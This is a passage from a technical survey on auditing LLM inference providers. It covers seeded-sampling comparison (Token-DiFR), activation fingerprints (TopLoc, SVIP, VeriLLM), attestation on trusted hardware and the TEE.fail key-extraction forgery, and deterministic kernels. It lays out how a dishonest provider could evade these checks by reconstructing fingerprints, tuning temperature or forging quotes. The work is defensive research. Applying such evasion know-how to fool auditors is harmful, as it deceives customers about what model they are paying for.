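Sampling software gets its random numbers from a generator that repeats the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed. Token-DiFR, the main method in *DiFR*, relies on this. Many serving programs, including vLLM, sample by drawing a random number *g* for every token in the vocabulary, multiplying it by the temperature *T* and adding the result to the token's logit ℓ. They then choose the token with the highest total,

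*z* = ℓ + *T* · *g*.

If *g* is −ln(−ln *u*), with *u* drawn evenly between 0 and 1, each token wins exactly as often as its ordinary sampling probability requires. Once the seed fixes *g*, only a difference in the logits can change the choice. An audit has five steps:

1. The auditor sends a prompt with a seed, and the provider generates a reply.
2. The auditor runs the prompt and reply through the reference copy in one pass to get the logits.
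3. At each position, the auditor regenerates the noise from the seed and finds the token with the highest total.
4. The score for that position is the highest total minus the total of the token that the provider returned. If the two tokens are the same, the score is zero.
5. The auditor caps extreme scores, averages the scores over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold taken from trusted runs.

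Here is one position with invented numbers, a vocabulary of three tokens and a temperature of 1:

| Token | Logit | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 2.00 | −0.10 | 1.90 |
| dog | 1.50 | 0.45 | 1.95 |
| fox | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The auditor expects "dog". An honest provider whose chips round differently might compute logits of 2.04 for "cat" and 1.48 for "dog". Its totals would be 1.94 for "cat" and 1.93 for "dog", so it would return "cat". The score would be 1.95 − 1.90 = 0.05, which rounding can easily explain. If the provider returned "fox", the score would be 1.45, far more than rounding would normally produce. An auditor without the seed would find "fox" unremarkable, because the model gives it a probability of 9%.

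### How much text Token-DiFR needs

Karvonen and colleagues generated replies to 2,000 prompts with three models of 8 to 30 billion parameters. They varied the GPUs and software to see how much honest runs differ, then introduced four faults. They report results as AUC, the probability that a batch of text from the faulty system scores higher than an honest batch of the same size. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The table covers Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models. Its last column counts only thresholds that flag at most 1% of honest batches, on a scale where 0.5 is again chance.

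| Fault | Tokens | AUC | AUC at up to 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | 300 | 0.999 | 0.977 |
| | 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| FP8 cache | 300 | 0.922 | 0.587 |
| | 3,000 | 0.998 | 0.930 |
| | 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 10,000 | 0.769 | 0.498 |

Comparison with a reference run detects 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens, though about 1,000 would be better for avoiding false accusations. Detecting the FP8 fault, which affects the model's cache of intermediate results for earlier tokens, takes about ten times as much text. The small temperature change went undetected when the baseline came from honest runs on several kinds of hardware, but a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it when the auditor used the same hardware and software as the provider.

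The test needs this much text because most tokens are nearly certain whatever the provider does, and only the rest provide evidence. The 4-bit copy of Qwen3-30B-A3B chose the same token as the reference 93% of the time, and even the correct model with the wrong seed did so 85% of the time.

The raw scores suggest that FP8 weights, which are not among the four main faults, could be hard to detect. An FP8 copy of Qwen3-30B-A3B matched the H200 reference run at 97% of positions, and so did an unaltered copy on older A100 GPUs. Detection looks easier for the two 8-billion-parameter models, where unaltered copies matched at 99% of positions and FP8 copies at 97%.

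Token-DiFR can also detect software faults. The researchers simulated a fault that corrupts the choice of token without changing the model, as a bug at Anthropic did in 2025. For one token in a hundred, the software ignored the probabilities and picked at random between the two most likely tokens. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, counting only the most extreme scores revealed the fault with an AUC of 1.0 at 10,000 tokens, while the average score did not reveal it.

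An auditor can use the method today without a shared seed by asking for greedy replies, because sampling at temperature zero involves no random noise. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues tested five hosts of Llama 3.1 8B this way, using about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's replies were close to the 16-bit reference and Silicon Flow's resembled those of a local FP8 copy, as each host had advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged further, but Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older prompt format, which probably explains much of their gap.

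### Fingerprints of the model's internal state

Tokens are a coarse record of a computation, since two quite different sets of logits can produce the same token. The activations behind those logits differ slightly even when the tokens agree. A provider could send all the activations, but a single layer of Llama 3.1 8B produces 4,096 numbers, or 8 kilobytes, per token. *TopLoc*, by Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues at the company Prime Intellect, reduces this to about 8 bytes per token.

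The provider takes the last layer's activations once every 32 tokens and keeps only the 128 largest, because rounding disturbs large values least. To record their positions and values compactly, it finds a polynomial that passes through all 128 position-value pairs and sends the coefficients. For example, if position 1 holds the value 5 and position 2 holds 8, the line *y* = 3*x* + 2 records both pairs with the coefficients 3 and 2. TopLoc does this with whole numbers modulo a chosen integer, and the complete fingerprint takes 258 bytes.

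The auditor runs the text through the reference model, finds the 128 largest activations and evaluates the polynomial at their positions. If the provider ran the same model, the polynomial's values should be close to the auditor's activations. TopLoc first compares their exponents, which give the order of magnitude, and rejects the fingerprint if more than 38 of the 128 differ. It then checks that the remaining digits are close.

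In the tests, honest runs on different GPUs and with different attention software had at most 28 mismatches. Substituting another model produced at least 125. A hidden instruction to praise tacos produced at least 67, so TopLoc can also expose an undisclosed system prompt. Ong and colleagues report perfect accuracy, although they chose the thresholds after studying error statistics from the same experiments. This hardly matters for detecting model substitution, because the gap between 28 and 125 is so wide, but it does matter for 8-bit formats, where they found only a small margin and expect reliable detection only if both sides use the same device and attention software.

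Activation-DiFR, the second method in *DiFR*, instead compresses the activations with a random matrix, which the provider and auditor each generate from a shared seed. Each multiplies its activation vector by the matrix, shrinking thousands of numbers to as few as two. The auditor then measures the distance between the two short vectors. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that such projections roughly preserve distances if they keep enough numbers.

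With Qwen3-30B-A3B, Activation-DiFR detected 4-bit weights from two tokens with an AUC of 0.9997, or 0.985 when only false-positive rates up to 1% are counted. It needed about 16 tokens to detect the FP8 cache with similar confidence. It also needed 25 to 75% less data than TopLoc for the same accuracy. However, it could not detect the temperature change at a low false-positive rate, because sampling happens after the activations it records.

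### Writing a text and reconstructing it

Both fingerprinting methods have a more serious weakness. They show that the claimed model produces these activations when given the text, but not that it generated the text. A provider can generate the reply with a small model, run the finished reply through the large model it claims to use in one pass, and send genuine fingerprints. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that TopLoc cannot detect this, and *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), a companion paper to *DiFR*, describes such fingerprints as proofs of reconstructability, not of authentic generation.

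This provider would save GPU time, though not memory or arithmetic. Karvonen and colleagues argue that it would save nothing, because it would still have to run the correct model. But a parallel pass through that model takes less GPU time than generation, for the provider as well as the auditor. If the pass takes a quarter as much GPU time as generating with the correct model, and generating with the small model takes a tenth, the provider uses 35% of the GPU time that honest service would need and still passes every check.

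Token-DiFR closes this gap because the small model's tokens would also have to agree with the large model's seeded choices. It would also expose padding in hidden reasoning if an auditor could see the reasoning, because invented tokens would score badly against the seed, though they would pass a fingerprint check like any other text. Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both methods when the stakes are high.

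They also tested an attack on Token-DiFR by a provider who knows what auditors measure. A quantized model tends to produce slightly more surprising text, and a provider can hide this by lowering the temperature until the average surprisal matches the reference. This attack reduced a surprisal-based test to almost chance. Token-DiFR still worked well, and its average score rose a little for the 4-bit copies of the two smaller models, because the wrong temperature caused further disagreements with the seed.

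A provider can still cheat in other ways. If it is audited only with greedy requests, it can serve the genuine model at temperature zero and a cheaper one at other temperatures. If only auditors send seeds, it could likewise serve the genuine model only when a request includes one. It can also make changes small enough to fall within the auditor's tolerance for rounding, which for a noisy model may be wide enough to include FP8 weights.

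### Audits by people who can't run the model

The methods so far require the auditor to have hardware that can run the claimed model, which most customers lack. *SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) moves most of the work to a platform that connects customers with small hosts. The platform trains a small network to extract a short vector from the claimed model's activations. It also gives each customer a secret and gives the provider only an encoded form of it. The customer uses the prompt and the secret to compute a label that the provider's vector should predict. If the activations come from another model, the prediction should be poor.

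Checking takes less than a hundredth of a second per request. Across five models of 13 to 70 billion parameters, SVIP wrongly flagged 3.0 to 4.4% of honest requests and missed fewer than 3% of substitutions. But the substitutes had at most seven billion parameters, so these rates are little evidence of how well SVIP detects quantization. The activations come from the prompt alone, so the vector doesn't show which model generated the reply.

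The secret is essential because, without it, Sun and colleagues could construct a vector that passed 99.9% of the time without running any language model. Even when the check uses a secret, a provider who collects enough examples can train a small model to imitate the right vectors, so the platform has to issue a new secret after 400 to 600 prompts.

VeriLLM is designed for networks in which strangers rent out their GPUs and no one trusts a central auditor. Several other members of the network rerun each finished reply in one pass. A member could save effort by approving everything unchecked, so each one must publish a commitment to the activations it computed. A public random draw then selects which values it must reveal. A smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, compares these with the provider's values and confiscates the deposit of anyone whose values are too far off. A provider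 who loses can appeal to a larger group.

Anyone can check the published record, but the scheme assumes that most verifiers in the whole network are honest. Wang and colleagues tested it on one model, Qwen2.5-7B. The exponents differed for one activation out of 3,584 when an Apple M4 checked an honest reply from an Nvidia GPU, and for 596 when the Nvidia GPU ran a quantized copy of the model. VeriLLM's token check treats the most probable token as correct, so it does not cover random sampling.

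### Measured rates and proved bounds

Some of these papers give formulas that resemble cryptographic soundness guarantees. Sun and colleagues prove that their method's error rates shrink exponentially as the number of requests grows. If both error rates are below 5% per request, 30 independent requests bring both below one in 100,000. In VeriLLM, if each revealed value exposes a false computation with probability α, the chance that *n* values all fail to expose it is at most (1 − α)ⁿ. If α is 5%, 92 values bring that chance below 1%.

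The mathematics is sound, but the 5% in each case has to come from experiments with particular substitutes. If a provider finds a better forgery, the rate changes and the bound no longer applies. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) separates a weaker standard, under which a scheme must reject the activations that a substitute model naturally produces, from a stronger one, under which it must also reject activations that a provider has fabricated to fit the committed weights. Most of the experiments with TopLoc and VeriLLM test only the weaker standard. *TensorCommitments* (2026) criticises TopLoc for checking one fingerprint at a single layer, which leaves the earlier layers unexamined. For Token-DiFR, nobody has proved a bound on what an adaptive provider could gain.

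This makes reference runs hard to place in Guo and colleagues' three families. A reference run gives an empirical guarantee, because it depends on measured thresholds. But like a cryptographic proof, it checks a particular computation and needs evidence that an ordinary API doesn't return. A proof system puts the heavy work on the provider, so the auditor needs neither the weights nor a large GPU. With a reference run, the provider does almost nothing extra and can keep serving its usual floating-point model, but someone else must hold the weights and repeat the computation. For a closed model, only the developer or an auditor it trusts can do that.

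Guo and colleagues' failing mark for robustness is therefore too harsh on Token-DiFR when the fault is a different model or 4-bit weights. In those cases, 300 to 1,000 tokens are enough to judge a single long reply, so a dishonest provider gets much less protection from mixing in genuine replies, the tactic that defeated the MMD test. The mark is closer to fair for 8-bit formats, because the auditor must pool thousands of tokens and can judge only the batch.

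## Whether attestation holds when the provider owns the machine

Chip makers designed trusted execution environments for customers who rent a server and don't trust the software that controls it. In an inference audit, the provider under suspicion may own the server and employ the people who maintain it. Intel, AMD and Nvidia exclude sophisticated physical attacks from what they promise to resist. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model" these products are supposed to cover. The exclusion matters little to a hospital that rents machines from Microsoft and worries about other tenants, but it may leave an auditor unprotected against the provider, the one party with a motive to cheat.

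### What the manufacturers promise

Nvidia publishes only high-level descriptions of its confidential mode and keeps most of the firmware closed. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the design from patents, open-source drivers and experiments on an H100. Nvidia assumes an attacker who may control the host's firmware and hypervisor, tamper with traffic between the processor and the GPU, install different GPU firmware or unplug the card. It does not promise to keep the service running or to protect against attacks such as opening the chip package to probe the memory inside, which Gu and colleagues consider difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

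However, the GPU cannot protect a workload without a confidential virtual machine on the main processor, which configures the GPU and holds the code and data before they reach it. Gu and colleagues conclude that anyone who compromises the virtual machine effectively undermines the GPU's protection too. Processor makers also promise less against physical attack. Intel says its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality and no integrity protection against attackers with physical capabilities.

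In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue announced TEE.fail, an attack that used cheap equipment to extract signing keys from current Intel and AMD servers, including Intel attestation keys. According to SecurityWeek, the attack also broke GPU attestation, because Nvidia relies on the confidential virtual machine as its trust anchor.

Intel's notice about the research, *TEE.fail* (2025), lists its 4th and 5th generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors and says that the finding does not change the company's position on physical attacks. The Hacker News (2025) reports that AMD told customers it plans no mitigations, for the same reason, and that there is no evidence that anyone has used the attack outside the laboratory. After two similar attacks a few weeks earlier, Intel had advised anyone who relies on attestation to understand the physical protection of the platforms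 they trust, but an auditor usually cannot inspect that protection.

### A forgery that passes every check

An attestation quote has a single signature covering the software measurement, the hash of the weights, the auditor's challenge and the key for the encrypted channel. A provider that holds the signing key can therefore fake them all while an ordinary server answers the requests with a cheaper model. The TEE.fail researchers forged a quote with meaningless measurements that still verified at Intel's highest trust level, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a mid-2026 survey by an engineer at Ritual, a blockchain company that uses this hardware. An auditor who compared the measurements with the published values would have rejected that quote, but a dishonest provider would copy the published values into its forgery.

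An auditor also can't detect a stolen key by requesting more quotes, and nobody has a basis for estimating how many keys have been stolen. With an output-only test, the auditor can estimate how often the test misses a substitute and can lower that rate by sending more prompts.

Most discussion of these attacks is about secrecy, meaning who can read the customer's data. An audit depends mainly on integrity, meaning that the attested software produced the reply and that the signed statement about it is true. Georgia Tech's announcement, *TEE.fail*, lists both privacy and correct computation among the promises of this hardware. A provider that secretly reads prompts violates the customer's privacy but may still be running the advertised model. However, a loss of secrecy can also undermine integrity, because the signing key is itself a secret. An attacker who can read only a small amount of protected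 data can sign false statements if that data includes the key. *Mind the Gap*, from Flashbots, which runs cryptocurrency services inside such machines, makes this point.

The weaknesses that Gu and colleagues found in Nvidia's software mostly affect secrecy. On their H100, the host could see some of the unencrypted messages that coordinate the processor and GPU. It might also be able to reorder, repeat or drop certain commands, a partial loss of integrity, but the researchers did not show that this could change which model runs. They reported the problems to Nvidia. They could not assess the software that carries model weights to the GPU because Nvidia does not publish its source code.

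The Ritual engineer points out that having several independent operators run the same work helps protect integrity, because a single honest one is enough to reveal a disagreement, but it also gives secrets more places to leak. For language models, this helps only if several operators host the model, and the auditor still has to distinguish disagreements caused by dishonesty from those caused by rounding.

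Cost is unlikely to deter a dishonest provider. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn et al., 2025) puts the cost of the equipment at under $1,000. A provider that overcharges by one cent per request, as in the earlier example of hidden reasoning tokens, would recover that within 100,000 requests. Hiring skilled workers and keeping everyone involved quiet would cost more.

### Renting from an independent data centre

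The simplest response is to have the provider rent confidential virtual machines from a large cloud company, so that it controls the software but has no physical access to the hardware. Rezabek and colleagues treat the data centre operator as a disinterested third party, assuming it would lose far more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain by tampering. They list AI inference providers among the services whose customers would benefit.

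The argument for trusting attestation is persuasive when the provider rents its machines from a cloud company. The cloud company gains nothing when its tenant serves an 8-bit model at the price of a 16-bit one, and the Ritual survey describes guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control at Google's data centres. Someone could still bribe an insider, but physical tampering there would involve several people and might leave traces.

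Attestation cannot rely on a disinterested data centre owner when that owner is also the provider. Amazon sells inference through Bedrock, and Google sells access to Gemini, so neither is disinterested when a customer audits those services. The same is true of any model developer with its own data centres. If a provider rented only floor space for its own machines, that would not help either if its staff could still visit them.

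### Proving where the machine is

A provider that claims to rent machines from Google still has to prove it. An ordinary attestation quote shows that a processor is genuine but not where it is, so a quote from a machine in a basement looks the same as one from a machine in a guarded building. A provider could also rent one real cloud machine to produce evidence of location, then combine that evidence with a quote from a machine under its own control.

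Google now offers a partial solution for Intel machines. Its customer guide, *TDX CVM attestation and provenance*, describes how a verifier can look up the processor identifier from the quote in a public registry of Google's hosts, then check that the quote also contains the identity of the particular virtual machine. This should defeat a provider that forges a quote with a key extracted from its own server, because the quote's processor identifier would not be in the registry. Flashbots has added the check to its verification software.

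The feature is new. The mid-2026 survey criticized Google for offering no such evidence and reported that work on it was under way. The feature applies only to Google's cloud, and the guide's example uses a machine without a GPU.

Intel has a more general proposal, Platform Ownership Endorsements, in which an owner signs a statement that a particular machine belongs to it. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026) set out the format in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, a July draft that is still open to change. Any hosting company could use it, so smaller data centres could offer the same assurance as Google. But according to the draft, an endorsement is only as trustworthy as whoever signs it. A provider that owns its servers could sign its own endorsement, which would be valid but would only confirm that the machine belongs to the provider being audited.

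Both methods show who owns the hardware but not what the host's software is doing. Rezabek and colleagues add a second signed record from a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip that the cloud company certifies. This record and the processor's quote both contain measurements of the virtual machine's startup, so the auditor can compare them and detect evidence taken from two different machines. When a customer rents a whole server, the scheme also measures the hypervisor. They proved the scheme's security in a formal model and built a prototype on Google's cloud. The scheme does not currently work on AMD processors, which record measurements only at launch, and it requires the cloud company to give customers access to the security chip.

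All these methods depend on accurate inventories. Flashbots warns that a dishonest operator could hand an endorsed machine to an accomplice without resetting it, and that a stolen machine would keep its identity until the endorsement expired or someone revoked it. A key could also leak before the processor reached the data centre. Elod raised this worry about second-hand processors in a post on Intel's user forum, *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*, which had received no reply by November 2025. One remedy is a factory reset on arrival, which gives the machine a new identity so that quotes forged under the old one would not match a current endorsement.

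### Revoking stolen keys

Manufacturers can revoke a compromised key, and a careful auditor checks whether they have. Nvidia's verification software uses an online service to check whether any certificate in the GPU's chain has been revoked, and Google tells customers in its guide to download Intel's revocation lists.

Revocation works only after someone reports the theft. A cloud company that finds an intruder will report it, but a provider that extracted the key from its own server has a strong reason not to. Intel could revoke the keys of all affected processors as a precaution, but honest owners of three generations of servers would then be unable to attest, and the replacement keys could be extracted the same way. The Ritual engineer says the weakness will last as long as the hardware because no firmware update can repair it. According to Intel, a stronger memory-protection mode on its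 newer processors gives additional protection against one of the two earlier attacks. Intel's notice on TEE.fail lists no equivalent protection against that attack.

Endorsements have a similar weakness, because the draft by Bronk and colleagues has no built-in way to revoke a single endorsement and relies on expiry dates. Intel's software sets a default lifetime of five years, though the draft advises owners to keep it short. An auditor could refuse endorsements older than, say, three months, which would limit how long a stolen machine stays useful.

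### Binding the GPU to the virtual machine

TEE.fail worked without extracting a key from the GPU. Each Nvidia GPU signs its report with a key derived from a unique secret fused into it during manufacture. The encrypted connection between the GPU and the virtual machine seems to tie the GPU to the CPU, as does PAL\*M's single attestation quote for both.

Evidence that a particular GPU ran a particular model is only as reliable as the processor's signature. According to Gu and colleagues, the GPU's report contains hashes of components such as its firmware and configuration, plus the driver version. Their description includes nothing that identifies the virtual machine or the model weights. The auditor therefore has to rely on the virtual machine's evidence to connect the GPU to the model, and a provider with a stolen signing key can forge that evidence. The provider could then attach a genuine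 report from a GPU that did none of the work.

Closer binding prevents a provider from pairing an honest virtual machine with an unprotected GPU. But the GPU itself would have to sign a record of the weights and the reply for attestation to hold after a processor key is stolen, and none of the designs described here has the GPU do this.

### The legal risk of tampering

Attestation means a provider must commit more serious misconduct to cheat, though it can't make cheating impossible. A provider that quietly serves an 8-bit model can blame a configuration error, and Anthropic's bugs in 2025 show how plausible that excuse can be. It couldn't explain away extracting a signing key and forging attestations as a mistake. Customers who have a contract with a known company can also sue.

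How much this deters a provider depends on the chance of getting caught. If cheating saves a provider $5 million and exposure would cost it $500 million, cheating is unprofitable on average when the chance of exposure is above 1%. The chance is probably higher than 1% for a large company with many employees and a public reputation, since anyone involved could reveal the cheating. Anonymous resellers, such as the operators of the shadow APIs, have far less to lose because they could close and reopen under another name.

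Auditors are more likely to detect a model substitution if they also test outputs. A forged attestation quote does not change the substitute model's outputs, so API-TAIL would detect the replacement of Qwen3.8-27B by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash whether or not the provider presented a valid attestation. It would be much less useful for detecting quantization.

Guo and colleagues rated GPU TEEs as passing on robustness. That seems fair for a host that rents from an independent cloud and can prove it, but too generous for a provider with physical control of its servers. In that case, the hardware protects only against attacks through software, and the auditor relies mainly on the provider's fear of exposure.

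Software attacks are a smaller but real problem for auditors. Gu and colleagues list a dozen studies that found flaws in AMD's and Intel's confidential virtual machines. The manufacturers can usually fix these flaws with updates. A quote includes the platform's security version, so an auditor can reject machines that lack the updates.

### Who checks the code

Even a genuine quote from a well-guarded machine only identifies the software. The auditor or a third party still has to read the code to check that it loads the right weights, applies the stated sampling settings and counts tokens correctly. The source repository, exact code version and software image hash identify the code to review. Phala's documentation lists them among the data attached to an attestation, though only "when available".

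Outside reviewers cannot inspect some parts of the system. According to the Ritual survey, Google signs the firmware that starts its confidential machines and publishes the binary but not the source code, so outsiders would have to reverse-engineer it. Microsoft has published the source code of the corresponding layer on Azure, but outsiders cannot confirm that the running version was built from it. Nvidia supplies the reference values that verifiers compare its GPU firmware against. A match shows that Nvidia approved the firmware, but the auditor has to trust Nvidia about what the firmware does.

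Measurements can also miss things that affect the software. The same survey describes research from 2025 in which a malicious host used the configuration data it supplies at startup to interfere with a protected machine's memory. Intel's design can record this data, but Google published no signed reference values for it, so an auditor would not know what values to expect. Launch measurements also don't cover software that a machine loads later. Intel provides registers for recording this software, but AMD's measurement stops at launch. On AMD machines, the code measured at launch therefore has to check whatever it loads later, as Tinfoil's does with the weights.

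Reviews also go out of date. Any change to the measured software produces a new hash, so a provider that updates its serving program every week would need 52 approvals a year. If the auditor approves updates without reading them, the quote shows only that the provider is running the software it said it would run.

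## How to tell honest numerical variation from cheating

When a provider's output differs from a reference run, the auditor has to decide whether the difference is a fault. Two honest runs of the same model on the same prompt can produce different text, so the auditor needs a stricter standard for comparison. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines inference as deterministic if two requests with the same prompt and the same initial sampler state always get bit-for-bit identical logits at every position that both replies reach. The weights, number formats, hardware and software stay fixed, but the mix of other customers' requests on the server may change.

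### How far honest runs diverge

Few hosted services meet that standard. Cai and colleagues collected mismatched greedy replies from hosted services, but some of those services may have altered the model, so the mismatches may not all be honest variation. The shifts they found in log probabilities are better evidence of honest variation, because Cai and colleagues controlled every machine in that test.

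Replies can differ even when the hardware and software stay the same. For a September 2025 blog post, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 agreed on the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd token, where 992 replies gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After that, the model was continuing two different texts, so later tokens could differ however precise the arithmetic was.

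The most common reply appeared 78 times, so an auditor who required an exact match with one particular reply would have rejected this honest server at least 92% of the time.

Accepting a partial match between finished replies doesn't reliably separate honest variation from cheating. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) proposes accepting prose if at least 10% of its characters match a replay. In the paper's tests, replies from different providers matched at 11.4% on average, so a typical substitute would pass (the paper mistakenly describes 11.4% as well below the threshold). Token-DiFR avoids this by comparing one position at a time.

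### Why other customers' requests change the result

A GPU runs each operation with a small program called a kernel. Serving software often chooses the kernel, or how the kernel divides the work, based on the number of requests in the batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of adding four numbers. With one request in the batch, the GPU has spare processing units, so two units each add a pair and the kernel combines the results as (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*). With four requests, there is enough work to keep the units busy, so one unit adds each request's four numbers in order, as ((*a* + *b*) + *c*) + *d*.

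Suppose the three-digit machine from the earlier example adds 1000, 4, 4 and 4. Adding them in order gives 1000, because each 4 is lost in rounding. Adding them in pairs gives 1000 + 8, which rounds to 1010. The customer's request is the same in both cases, and only the number of other requests has changed.

According to Thinking Machines Lab, a server that received exactly the same set of requests would give exactly the same replies, but no customer controls what other customers send. The company disputes the common explanation that results vary because the GPU's parallel units finish in an unpredictable order. It multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical bits each time.

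Factors other than batch size may also change a model's output. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports that 16 of 20 repeated GPU runs of a fixed model on a fixed input matched the first run token for token. The paper attributes the differences in the other four to the order of floating-point operations but does not identify the kernel responsible. Qin and colleagues found that the logits can also change when servers split long prompts into chunks or reuse stored results from earlier requests.

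### Serving an exact integer model

Adding integers in any order gives the same total, provided the total stays within range. A provider that serves an integer model, such as the one Solberg defined for Sable, can therefore batch requests in any way and still get the same logits. The rules for rounding and sampling are also exact. An auditor with the weights could rerun the integer model on different hardware and require every token to match, even without a cryptographic proof.

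This leaves a dishonest provider no numerical allowance to exploit during inference, but the provider could try to degrade the model beforehand, when converting it to integers. Sable's proof covers only the integer version, not the 16-bit original. For an open-weight model, the auditor can check the conversion by repeating it, because Solberg's program always produces the same integer model from the same checkpoint. If the weights are secret, the customer has to trust the developer's conversion.

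An honest provider loses some accuracy, as Sable's comparison with 16-bit Qwen showed, and has to replace its usual serving software. It also can't truthfully advertise the result as the 16-bit model.

### Making floating-point kernels repeatable

Thinking Machines Lab kept floating-point arithmetic and fixed the order of the additions. It rewrote the kernels for the three operations where the batch can change that order: normalization, matrix multiplication and attention. Attention was the hardest. To combine results from 1,000 earlier tokens, an ordinary kernel might divide them into four groups of 250 on a quiet server and into fewer groups on a busy one. The new kernel always uses groups of 256, with the remaining 232 tokens in a final group, so the number of other requests does not affect the order.

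With these batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical, but the kernels were slower. Generating 1,000 short replies with Qwen3-8B on one GPU took 26 seconds with ordinary vLLM, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after the company improved the attention kernel.

vLLM now has a batch-invariant mode, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode for SGLang, another serving program. The slowdown can affect customers who never asked for repeatable replies. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), making one of 11 simultaneous requests deterministic cut the server's total throughput by 56%, because the whole batch had to use the slower kernels.

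Zhao and colleagues, at Nanjing University and Tencent, recovered much of the lost speed with a method called CoRun. They noticed that most ordinary kernels give a request the same result wherever it sits in a batch, if the batch size stays the same. CoRun processes each prompt alone, then fills every generation batch to a fixed size with dummy entries. In one measurement with 32 requests, a generation step took 19.4 milliseconds with ordinary kernels, 88.4 with batch-invariant ones and 32.6 with CoRun. Across their tests, CoRun's throughput was 15% to 324% higher than batch-invariant inference.

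Repeatable generation may not be enough for an audit, because the auditor's single pass over a finished reply can use different kernels from the token-by-token generation that produced it. To test this difference, Qin and colleagues generated replies, fed the text back in as finished input and compared the logits. The table shows how many comparisons matched bit for bit on an H200 GPU. FA3 and Triton are two implementations of attention.

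| Serving software | Llama 3.1 8B, different batches | Llama 3.1 8B, generated or read back | Gemma 3 4B, different batches | Gemma 3 4B, generated or read back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, ordinary | 177 of 296 | 53 of 384 | 70 of 296 | 5 of 384 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, FA3 | 296 | 384 | 193 | 5 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, Triton | 296 | 384 | 242 | 192 |
| SGLang, deterministic, FA3 | 296 | 384 | 206 | 5 |
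| SGLang, deterministic, Triton | 296 | 3 | 256 | 3 |
| Vosti | 296 | 384 | 296 | 384 |

An auditor who trusted the word "deterministic" and demanded equal logits would have accused an honest host of cheating when it ran Gemma under any of the four production settings. The mismatches may be tiny, and Qin and colleagues do not call them bugs, but an equality test fails on a difference of any size. CoRun's guarantee likewise covers repeated generation, so an auditor might have to regenerate the reply token by token and lose the saving from a single pass.

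Qin and colleagues built Vosti, which uses the same kernels to generate text and to read it back. They used automated tools to prove that scheduling and stored results cannot change the logits, assuming the GPU compiler is correct. Vosti's results matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. On workloads that were mostly generation, it was 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but slower than SGLang's deterministic mode and the ordinary modes of both vLLM and SGLang.

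If the auditor can reproduce the provider's exact set-up, an equality test can detect almost any cheating, because even a slight change to the weights would normally alter some bits of the logits. *EigenAI* (2026) uses such a test to settle disputes between independent re-runs. However, the provider has to commit to its set-up in advance, or it could blame any mismatch on a new driver. CoRun's guarantee does not hold across different GPU models, kernel versions, number formats or ways of dividing the model among GPUs. *Hawkeye* (2026) aims to loosen the hardware requirement by reproducing GPU arithmetic on a CPU.

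Repeatable output also doesn't show that a provider is using the right weights unless the auditor compares it with output from those weights. An 8-bit copy of the model running on deterministic kernels will give the same answer every time. Requiring repeatability also reduces an honest provider's throughput and means it has to coordinate each software upgrade with its auditors.

### Allowing a tolerance and settling disputes

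A provider can keep its usual kernels if the auditor accepts small differences. Yao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *TAO*, set a separate tolerance for each operator, meaning each basic step such as a matrix multiplication or a softmax. Their scheme is optimistic, in the sense that a result stands unless someone challenges it:

1. The model's owner publishes commitments to the weights, the sequence of operators and the tolerances.
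2. The provider runs the model and commits to the input and output.
3. A challenger reruns the model. If the outputs differ by more than the tolerance, it opens a dispute.
4. The provider divides the computation into parts and commits to the values passing between them. The challenger reruns the parts and picks the first whose output is outside the tolerance.
5. They divide that part again and repeat until one operator remains. Both sides already agree on its inputs.
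6. A check of that operator decides the dispute, and the loser forfeits a deposit.

Yao and colleagues split the computation in two each round and needed 11 to 13 rounds for models with up to about 5,000 operators. The final check starts from inputs that both sides accept, so it has to allow only for rounding in one operator, not for errors carried over from earlier ones.

The tolerance can come from theory. If a computer adds *n* numbers and each operation has a relative rounding error of at most *u*, the total error is at most

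(*n* − 1)*u* / (1 − (*n* − 1)*u*) × (|*x*₁| + … + |*xₙ*|).

For 32-bit numbers, *u* is 2⁻²⁴. With 4,096 numbers of size about 1, the formula permits an error of about 1. That is generous, because if the numbers are a random mix of positive and negative, their sum is typically only about 64. Yao and colleagues therefore use a version that assumes rounding errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. It permits an error of about 0.06 and holds with probability at least 99.93%.

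Yao and colleagues ran 50 inputs per model on four kinds of GPU, recorded how much each operator's results varied, and set empirical tolerances at three times the largest differences. For the language models they tested, the measured errors were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical limits. If the last operator passes the theoretical check, a committee reruns it and votes using the empirical tolerance, which requires an honest majority.

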